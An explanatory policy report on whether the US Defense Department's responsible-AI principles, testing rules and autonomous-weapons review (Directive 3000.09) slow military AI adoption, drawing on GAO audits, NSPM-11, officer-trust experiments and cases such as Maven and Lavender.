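# Do responsible-AI requirements slow US military AI adoption too much?

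## The requirements and the dispute over them

The United States Department of Defense (DoD, or the Pentagon) has had ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) since February 2020. They apply to all of its AI, from office software to weapons. DoD uses the term "responsible AI" for putting these principles into practice when it designs, tests, fields and uses AI. Since September 2025 the department has also used the secondary name Department of War.

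DoD's present leaders hold that these requirements slow adoption because testing, certification and other approvals keep useful systems away from soldiers. Their predecessors argued that the work of making AI trustworthy gets it into use sooner, because soldiers do not use software they distrust. Human rights and civil liberties groups think the requirements are too weak to affect the pace much either way.

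Part of the disagreement comes from how much the word "requirements" covers. Test and evaluation means checking that a system works as intended in realistic conditions, before and after it reaches the field. An authorization to operate is the cybersecurity approval that any software needs before it can run on a DoD network. In a weapons legal review, military lawyers check that a weapon, with or without AI, complies with the law of war. DoD Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, adds a review by senior officials for certain autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system is one that can pick its own targets and attack them after a person has switched it on, with no more input from an operator.

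Much military AI is not a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cites officials who said DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. The best known is Maven, which picks out objects in imagery and video. It is a decision-support system, meaning it finds or ranks possible targets for people who then decide. A program like that can wait months for a network approval that all software needs, a delay caused by the Pentagon's bureaucracy rather than its AI ethics requirements.

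### The five principles

The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) lists the official principles as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee of academics and business people that advises the Pentagon, wrote the original version. The supporting document to the board's *AI Principles* (2019) explains what each principle would mean in military use.

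*Responsible* means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care and stay answerable for developing, deploying and using AI. The Board reasoned that before DoD can hold a commander responsible for ordering operators to use an AI system in combat, it must give her training, a picture of the situation and information about how the system behaves, so that her decision is informed. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Board quoted a US statement to a 2016 arms-control meeting, which defended the word by arguing that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and how close civilians are. This flexibility gives commanders discretion but means their critics have little to hold them to.

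*Equitable* means taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. The Board gave the example of a model that helps choose service members for promotion, which may repeat any skew in the past decisions it learns from. The Board expected this principle to matter more in personnel offices than in combat. It also considered some bias desirable, such as a targeting system's bias toward enemy combatants and away from civilians.

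Under the *traceable* principle, the relevant people must understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation must be open to audit. A log of who used a system, and for what purpose, would show when a unit had used a model for a job its builders never intended. But front-line equipment has little weight and power to spare for data storage, and the Board thought this trade-off needed research.

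A *reliable* system has explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD tests it within those uses for as long as it is in service. Some systems are hard to test this way. A decision aid that makes predictions from a constant stream of new field data, for example, may have no known right answer for testers to compare it with. The Board also wanted the effort to match the stakes, with a high level of assurance where lives depend on the system and perhaps none where no one's life, well-being or property is at risk.

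*Governable* systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate them if they behave in unintended ways. The Board said that a high-risk system that detects conditions outside its intended domain should refer back to a human operator or halt. It did not demand a complete off switch for every system. DoD may already use non-AI systems that operators cannot recall after a certain point, and the Board noted that holding AI to a higher standard could constrain the department.

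DoD kept the five headings but loosened some of the wording. The Board proposed making people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their use, but the official version omits "outcomes." It also omits the Board's references to harm and mentions bias and "unintended consequences" in general terms.

### How the Board drafted and defended them

DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board for AI principles in July 2018. According to the short version of the Board's *AI Principles*, the study took 15 months and drew on more than 100 experts and almost 200 pages of public comments. The experts included retired four-star generals, human rights attorneys, arms control activists and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The Board tried out the draft in a tabletop exercise and in a classified "red team" session, where participants tested it against intelligence about how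 AI might appear in war. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians also scrutinized the draft for operational problems it might cause.

C4ISRNET's *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles* (2019) reported that Michael McQuade, a Board member and vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the result as giving clarity to the people who would use the systems and to the public. The Board denied any wish to "restrict the Department's capabilities". It drew a comparison with the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which by its count had sailed more than 162 million miles without a reactor accident. The comparison shows that the military can run a dangerous technology under strict discipline. It is weaker evidence about pace, because the Board did not discuss how long that discipline took to build or how much it slowed the fleet.

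One of the Board's twelve recommendations, which later arguments often overlook, was that DoD sort its uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk. DoD would then encourage rapid adoption of mature technology in low-risk uses and reserve the closest scrutiny for immature or dangerous applications. Under this approach, a scheduling tool would not go through the same checks as a missile.

### From principles to a program

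A memorandum from the Department of Defense (2021), which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks issued on May 26 of that year, turned the principles into a program with six "tenets":

- governance, meaning clear oversight and accountability across the department;
- warfighter trust, through training, testing, real-time monitoring and feedback from users;
- tools and policies for the whole life of an AI product, including its purchase;
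- Responsible AI criteria in the formal requirements that a new system has to meet;
- cooperation with industry, universities and allies;
- a workforce that understands Responsible AI.

Hicks gave officials 150 days, until late October 2021, to produce a final plan. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) followed in 2022. It divides the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigns each to an office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which DoD set up to lead its AI work, supplies guidance and policy, while the military services and defense agencies carry out the work and find their own people and money for it. GAO still found problems with collaboration and staffing in 2026.

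### The 2021 commission: field AI now, and make it trustworthy

While Hicks's staff were starting out, DoD had recent advice from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had asked to study AI and national security. *The Final Report*, from March 2021, urged the department to have the foundations for widespread AI integration in place by 2025. The United States "must act now to field AI systems", the commissioners wrote in the *Final Report Executive Summary*. In a passage that appears in The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, they described the Pentagon as attempting to change direction "without urgency". In an extract in The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI*, they wrote that "antiquated technology, cumbersome processes" and outdated incentives were holding back the department's technologists and soldiers,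 and they did not include ethical principles in that list.

The same commissioners devoted a chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, to trustworthiness. They warned that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders and operators will reject them, and Congress and the public will withhold money and support. They also held that DoD needed an entirely new type of test and evaluation, because the methods it used on older systems were inefficient at showing how AI would perform alongside people and other machines. The National Academies (2023) took up this passage in their own study.

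The Commission wanted AI in the field at once, but it also wanted confidence in that AI to come from a kind of testing that did not yet exist. Until someone develops the new methods, a commander with an urgent need has to wait or accept a risk that nobody has measured well. The Commission acknowledged this, writing that acceptable performance is often linked to a decision to accept some risk. That statement leaves open how much risk to accept and who decides. The Defense Innovation Board had warned that test ranges might be inadequate and that testing every interaction between layered AI systems might be impossible. Some of the delay that people blame on a testing rule may therefore come from a shortage of ranges and workable methods, which waiving the rule would not fix.

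### The argument that trust produces speed

Biden-era officials argued that responsible-AI requirements would speed adoption. Testing would show commanders and operators how well a system works and where it fails, giving them well-founded confidence to use it. Hicks's Department of Defense memorandum tied testing, monitoring and user feedback to "trusted and trustworthy" AI and argued that trust improves military capability and builds confidence among soldiers and the public. The Pathway, as GAO summarizes it, argued that Responsible AI speeds adoption by fostering trust and accuracy and overcoming hesitancy. CDAO gave its Responsible AI Division the job of accelerating adoption, partly by streamlining policy barriers.

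Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran DoD's AI center when the department adopted its AI principles, went further. He predicted in the department's announcement that a country that successfully put such principles into practice would "lead in AI for many years".

Testing could plausibly speed adoption by building trust, but these documents assert this without measuring it. The Commission's warning supports only the claim that soldiers will abandon AI that keeps failing. They may not take up AI that has passed its tests, since a well-tested tool can still be awkward or irrelevant to the job. Testing also may not save time overall. If a system spends a year in evaluation and soldiers then adopt it two months faster, the net delay is still ten months. The term "justified confidence" includes the adjective because people sometimes trust software that nobody has tested properly. In that case,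 skipping the tests would bring faster use along with more mistakes.

### The case for removing barriers

The Trump administration made its first structural change on August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Until then, its chief had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Feinberg's stated aim was to deliver capabilities faster by unifying AI strategy, development and implementation. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the move as "an effective demotion". Shanahan, by then retired, said it would signal to the force that AI "isn't a priority", while supporters said it would help move AI from the laboratory to the battlefield. Both sides were arguing about speed. Shanahan's view has some precedent. Senior officials reportedly said that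 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, had lost influence under the same reporting line, and Congress later ordered its director to report directly to the Secretary.

Secretary Pete Hegseth made the fuller argument in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He wrote that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its designers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the term or estimate either risk. He ordered CDAO to measure how fast systems are deployed, how much people use them and how they affect missions. He did not ask it to measure errors or harm to civilians, and without those measurements no one can later check his comparison of the risks.

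Under the heading of "blockers", the strategy covers:

- data sharing;
- authorizations to operate;
- test and evaluation, and certification;
- contracting;
- hiring and talent management;
- other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding.

The list includes test and evaluation but not ethics review. Testing is the practical core of Responsible AI, since the reliable principle is largely a promise to test. Hegseth called for DoD to eliminate "blockers to" the items on the list, which could mean removing whatever keeps testers from working quickly. However, the closing phrase about "other policies that inhibit" suggests that he sees testing itself as an obstacle. His speech at SpaceX that month does not resolve the ambiguity. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports him as saying that barriers to data sharing, testing and the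 other items were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

For enforcement, the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The Board appears able to waive procedures that derive only from the AI Ethical Principles, because those rest on a Secretary's memorandum, but it cannot waive tests that Congress has written into law. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models available to the force within 30 days of their public release. Unless a company gives DoD early access, any evaluation before deployment has to fit into that period, which limits testing even when no requirement is waived.

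In the speech, Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department employs securely and within the law, and said "equitable AI" was over. The strategy adds that DoD must have models free of usage policies that limit lawful military applications. It does not repeal the 2020 principles by name, but it directs CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line. In October 2026, GAO was still describing Responsible AI as the means of implementing those principles.

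### NSPM-11 and the duty to test

On June 5, 2026, President Trump extended the argument to all national security agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its purpose section attributes "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" to previous administrations. It does not identify a rule that caused a delay or a system that arrived late. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, is slightly more specific. It says that the Biden-era memorandum replaced by NSPM-11 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates".

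The operative sections keep much of what came before. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must apply "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Trump gave the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for such tests, called for a dedicated AI test range, and ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. "Controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, is close to the old governable principle. Commanders remain accountable, as they were under the old responsible principle. A ban on embedding "ideological bias" replaces the equity principle, but nothing clearly replaces the demand for auditable methods and data sources.

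Readers disagree over how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) found a decisive shift from cautious governance to speed. Nguyen and Horowitz's reading in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* is closer to the memorandum's provisions. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging capabilities, sees more continuity than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of accountability. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Its provisions on testing support their reading, while "speed first" better describes Hegseth's strategy. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties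 group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

### Do rivals face fewer constraints?

NSPM-11 also rests on a comparison with competitors. In its purpose section, the White House says they fielded AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while American agencies struggled with bureaucracy, but it names no country there and cites no evidence. Most of this debate concerns China, and the Defense Innovation Board had already pointed in 2019 to China's public commitment to lead the world in AI by 2030. That commitment does not show what a Chinese officer must do before using a new system.

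Even if China's rules are looser, that alone would not support the White House's conclusion. A military with few ethical constraints can still adopt AI slowly if its commanders refuse to delegate decisions, its procurement offices are cumbersome or its officers distrust the software. The American commissioners' warning about unreliable systems applies to any army, since a model that fails outside its training conditions will do so whoever uses it. Supporting the White House's conclusion would require evidence about Chinese testing rules, purchasing and actual use, and some sign that lighter oversight had put working systems into the field sooner. In his memorandum, Trump tells the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI uses, governance and policies.

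The Board had started from much the same view of authoritarian rivals but drawn the opposite lesson, that the United States should compete on norms as well as technology. Which lesson is right depends heavily on how well the rivals' AI works. American testing is an advantage if looser oversight leaves rivals with unreliable systems, but if their systems work just as well, each month of testing does more harm than it would in peacetime without rivals.

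## Responsible AI in practice: testing, user trust and errors in war

Responsible AI can slow an American project only by adding work. CDAO laid out much of that work in its Responsible AI Toolkit, an online collection of questions, checklists and software that helps a project team turn the five ethical principles into specific tasks. None of the toolkit is compulsory in itself.

### One project, step by step

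In the guide to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, CDAO takes an object-detection project as an example. Suppose, then, that a team is building software that finds vehicles in drone video and flags them for an analyst. CDAO divides the team's work into six stages, abbreviated as SHIELD:

1. Set foundations. The team identifies the laws, policies and principles that apply, along with the harms the software could cause. It records each risk as a short "statement of concern", for instance that the model may mistake farm trucks for military ones.
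2. Hone operationalizations. The team decides how to measure each concern, perhaps by counting false alarms on civilian vehicles.
3. Improve and innovate. The team looks for fixes. CDAO suggests tools that estimate how far to trust the model in a given case, such as a detector for images unlike those in its training data.
4. Evaluate status. The team tests the software against the measures it chose.
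5. Log for traceability. It checks that its records are complete and notes where it still lacks a good test.
6. Detect. Once the software is in use, the team watches for declining performance.

Some questions are labeled "gate", meaning the team should settle them before moving to the next stage. In some cases the project has to set its own pass mark, because CDAO expects the project's experts to know what is appropriate. A matrix shows who should answer each question and whom they should consult, so a program manager doesn't have to explain the training data. But the team largely checks its own answers, and the current version has no tool for assigning accountability for the gates, which CDAO left to a future version.

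The process is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. A team can complete all of it, do only the gates, or ignore it. The vehicle finder would still need an authorization to operate, but that cybersecurity check would reveal little about how the software handles farm trucks. Directive 3000.09 requires projects to show that they have plans for following the ethical principles, and CDAO offers the toolkit as a way to do so. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it would not normally apply to software that only points things out to an analyst.

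Voluntary advice can become an expectation. CDAO tells teams that the toolkit's paperwork will help them in legal and cybersecurity reviews, and a reviewer who has seen a full set of documents from one team may start to want it from the next. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* rejects the "common objection" that Responsible AI impedes soldiers, but gives no fielding times. CDAO also lists more than 70 tools, most of them open-source, which teams must put through the normal software approval process before use.

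### What the work costs

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* gives a rare estimate of the effort involved. It describes a trial in which 11 technology vendors completed ethics worksheets, which CDAO later drew on for its toolkit. The unit estimated two to six hours per worksheet at each of three stages (planning, development and deployment), though the time varied considerably with a project's risk. Even several worksheets would take days rather than months.

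The estimate leaves out a lot. The unit called the demand on staff "considerable" because each project had a program manager, a technical expert and support from a dedicated Responsible AI team. Some vendors could not tell whether the guidelines were law, which led to needless exchanges with company lawyers. The unit had no systematic way to decide which projects needed close attention, although three years earlier the Defense Innovation Board had recommended sorting AI by risk.

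Vendors that understood Responsible AI well tended to perform better overall. This is weak evidence that the ethics work improved anything, because there were only 11 vendors and a competent engineering team would probably be good at both Responsible AI and the rest of the work. The unit also reported that, after deployment, DoD in many cases lacked the people or tools to monitor the software and relied on vendors to monitor themselves.

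### How much of it DoD carries out

GAO's audit, which ran from September 2024 to October 2026, suggests that many projects do only part of this work. GAO surveyed 10 components, including all the services except the Coast Guard, about one AI project each. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers mostly predate Hegseth's AI strategy. GAO cautioned that the answers cannot be generalized to the whole department.

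Four of the 10 respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Six had identified risks in using the system in the field. Seven expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Some projects were at an early stage. Components had made more progress in their guidance, where nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo and not a department instruction.

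The central program was also understaffed and incomplete. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April 2026, almost four years after DoD published it. By that February, CDAO had filled three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI posts and thought it was unlikely to fill the rest while restructuring. The working council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including guidance on generative AI. The gap in meetings began under the Biden administration, which had set up the program.

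That gap caused problems. In Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, Joint Staff officials say they had trouble coordinating their work under the Pathway, and Air Force officials say they had trouble learning about other components' practices while building their own governance structure. The Marine Corps said it had no Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much of the software for finding targets is likely to run. DoD agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by October 22, 2026.

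Two years earlier, the DoD Inspector General had found similar disorder in a 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of governance at the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). A directive on CDAO's role was due in June 2022 but was still in draft in June 2024. More than 60 official documents still listed the four offices that had merged into CDAO as their owners, and the new drafts incorporated or canceled only six of those documents. CDAO and the Chief Information Officer, who runs DoD's information technology policy, disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant and therefore about who was responsible for it. Officials attributed the delay to the amount of coordination required and a shortage of policy staff.

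The Inspector General concluded that, without the directive, DoD "may not be effectively implementing" AI. CDAO called that claim credible but attributed the problem to the department's organizational silos. The Inspector General said it had no evidence for that explanation, and its report does not name a system that arrived late because the directive was missing.

This evidence makes it hard to blame Responsible AI for long delays across the department. CDAO had three people in its Responsible AI posts, at least 378 AI projects to cover and a toolkit that could not block any of them. None of these figures measures time, and a single high-risk project could still lose weeks if its managers took every gate seriously. But the clearest examples of friction involve people who did not know what the rules were or who was in charge. Finishing the guidance might fix that problem, but waiving the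 principles would not.

### Does oversight make officers more willing to use AI?

Even if the requirements take little time, they may be too weak to produce the trust that Biden-era officials promised. The best test of whether oversight affects trust is an experiment by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will draw future generals and admirals from this group.

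Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, its autonomy, the civilian deaths it caused and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed trust on average.

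| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 to +0.10 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.04 to +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Highest instead of lowest level of civilian deaths | −0.31 |

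Oversight raised the officers' trust by about a tenth of the scale. American and international regulation had similar effects, with no statistically significant difference between them. The officers' trust also did not depend on whether China or Russia had adopted the technology, which counts against the idea that fear of losing a race makes soldiers embrace AI.

The result partly supports the trust argument, but a one-line description of "regulation" is very different from a CDAO checklist. The effect of precision may be more relevant to testing, although Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was, whereas in a real unit somebody has to measure it first. The survey also recorded attitudes toward imaginary systems, without the fatigue and fear of a crisis, and trusting a system is not the same as using it. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of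 AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI they do not trust. In a hierarchy, an order may bring a system into use faster than trust does.

Users can also trust AI too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers used these responses to measure both automation bias (excessive reliance on a machine) and algorithm aversion (unwarranted distrust of one). The cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's.

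West Point teaches its cadets about AI, so the result fits the idea that training helps, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. They also cite earlier research in which people made more errors from over-relying on software when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system that does well in tests may therefore need more vigilant users. Distrust can also cause errors. By their account, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down.

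These experiments suggest that soldiers respond to evidence about a system and to the rules around it. Neither measured whether a unit with more oversight adopted AI sooner.

### Allies with similar rules

Allied militaries could offer a useful comparison, since they have adopted much the same principles. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the wording. The US standard for weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Britain's 2024 policy on military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, calls for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. All three leave a commander to decide what is appropriate, and they differ mainly in the accompanying procedures, training and audits.

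There appears to be no public data on whether Britain or other NATO members field comparable AI faster or slower than the United States. Without it, nobody can say whether the American rules slow adoption unusually. The Cove illustrates how vague rules can delay an urgent decision. In its scenario, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's AI has recommended, and spends some of that time asking a lawyer whose standard applies.

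### Maven and the war with Iran

Maven shows how far a military AI system could spread while DoD's principles were in force. DoD started it in 2017, and it has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help commanders identify and choose targets. Kahn and colleagues recount that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000.

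Kahn and colleagues describe this as a hundredfold reduction in the time needed for accurate targeting. The staffing figures also differ by a factor of a hundred, so the gain may be in labor as much as in speed. Sensors and networks also improved over those two decades. Still, this is a large gain from Maven, which expanded after DoD adopted its ethical principles. The principles did not prevent it, but one program is not enough to show whether Maven would have grown faster without them.

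In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reported that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

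The cause of the Minab strike is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir, which makes the Maven software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

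Each explanation points to a different safeguard. If the intelligence was out of date, testing the model's accuracy might have found nothing wrong, but a record of the data's age and source could have alerted someone. If officers ignored warnings, it was a failure of command. If people relied too much on the software, that would suggest a problem with training, or a pace of strikes that left them too little time to check. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, it is not possible to conclude from Minab that DoD skipped a Responsible AI step or that a stricter process would have saved the children. Minab does show that the stakes can be high even when software leaves the decision to a person and so normally falls outside the special review for autonomous weapons.

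### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza raised the question of how useful human review is when software supplies targets in large numbers. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 that the military relied heavily on target lists from AI systems. According to his report, one system, Lavender, identified suspected militants, and officers approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. Another system, Gospel, also recommended targets.

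According to The Cove, the Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military said its systems help human analysts and do not replace them, and it called the reported figures "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the military. They think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

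Under that reading, the commanders are responsible rather than the software, but the outcome is no safer. Lavender and Gospel operated under Israeli rules of engagement, so their use is not evidence that American safeguards failed or would have worked. Their use does show a gap in the American principles, which require "appropriate" judgment but set no minimum review time or maximum error rate. A US commander could approve AI-recommended targets very quickly and still claim to comply.

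## How autonomous weapons are approved, and whether approval causes delay

Maven and Lavender recommend targets to people. A weapon that picks its own targets comes under the Department of Defense's current *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Some of these weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. If responsible-AI requirements slow the adoption of any US weapons, these are the most likely ones.

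### An armed drone goes through the process

Suppose a company offers the Army a small armed drone that can find a tank with its camera and attack it, even if the enemy jams the drone's radio link. The directive applies because the drone is a weapon. An unarmed scouting drone would not be covered, and the directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

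Whether the drone needs senior review depends mostly on who selects the target.

| Job | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit one tank that the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Hit a particular tank formation that the operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Hit any tank of a certain model within a set area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down a mass of incoming drones at a staffed base, while an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
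| Jam enemy equipment without causing physical harm | Autonomous | No |

A drone that can work in both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review.

The second and third rows can be hard to tell apart. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the remaining steps to the drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes DoD for not making clear how narrow such a group must be. The directive's glossary partly settles this by excluding a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. But it doesn't settle a case Just Security describes, in which a tank formation scatters before the drone swarm sent after it arrives, and the swarm might then hunt for the individual tanks.

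The Army wants its drone to hunt any tank of a certain model, so it needs approval before "formal development". Formal development starts after the preliminary design review, and the company could have built and flown prototypes by then. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to agree. They check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the drone will keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. They also look at the risk to people and things that are not targets, the plans for testing and for following the AI Ethical Principles, and a preliminary legal review.

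Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research chief's place in the review, and the three officials want results instead of plans. Testers must have tried the drone in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Operators need training, controls they can easily understand and clear steps for switching functions off. The directive requires unintended attacks to be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no number for what is acceptable.

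A later version of the drone needs both approvals again if changes in its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures put it outside the original approval.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the directive's separate chapter on testing or its requirement for a legal review. The Army could therefore get a waiver of three signatures in a day and still have months of tests to run. The directive sets no deadline for the officials to decide, so readers cannot tell from it how long the signatures take.

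### The misreading debate

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each target, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment in the directive means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in DoD policy.

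Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted that confusion about the supposed ban extends to DoD itself. In June 2026, a DoD official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, though it may be what the military does in practice.

Such a misreading could cause delay that would not appear in any record. A program manager who thinks the directive bans a weapon won't propose it, and one who expects what CSIS called an "incredibly rigorous" review may choose a design that doesn't need one. The Altius drone, made by the defense company Anduril, is a possible example. Just Security reports that the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself but that in practice, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator makes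 the final decision to attack. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Fear of the review could explain why an operator makes that decision, but so could the technical limits of such weapons or a commander's ordinary caution. There is no public example of a program abandoned because of the directive.

The 2023 revision should have reduced any such fear. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw it at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. He added that the directive does not cover science and technology work, the phase that most advanced autonomous weapons were still in. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 original and examined the new text in detail in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), told Breaking Defense that the old version left people unsure whom to approach or how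 to start a review. The revision added a flowchart and a working group that can tell a program whether it needs a review. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which is usually skeptical of such weapons, thought managers would take the revision as a "green light".

The revision also widened the exemptions. Weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attack were already exempt, but they no longer have to be at the base or on the ship, as long as they are on the same network. A new exemption covers weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles, provided they fire at equipment and an operator supervises them. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, said the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" in this exemption, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. Weapons that fire at equipment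 can also still kill people, such as the crews of enemy tanks.

### How many weapons have gone through review?

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that DoD had not yet required any weapon to go through senior review. The directive was then more than six years old, so the review itself can't have delayed any program in that time. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review or the Deputy Secretary had granted waivers.

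After the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, DoD stopped answering questions about weapon reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department refused for months to discuss any particular weapon and gave no reason. One senior official said in August 2023 that the new process had started but that the details were classified. There is no public count of reviews or waivers, and no public figure for how long a review takes.

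DoD may have good reasons not to name a weapon it is developing. Publishing only the number of reviews and their average length would reveal much less, and would show whether the review is a bottleneck. Without those figures, neither critics nor defenders of the review can show whether it has delayed anything since 2019.

### The weapons legal review

The Army's drone would need a weapons legal review even if it had no AI, so abolishing the AI Ethical Principles would not save the time the review takes. The Department of Defense requires this review whenever it intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

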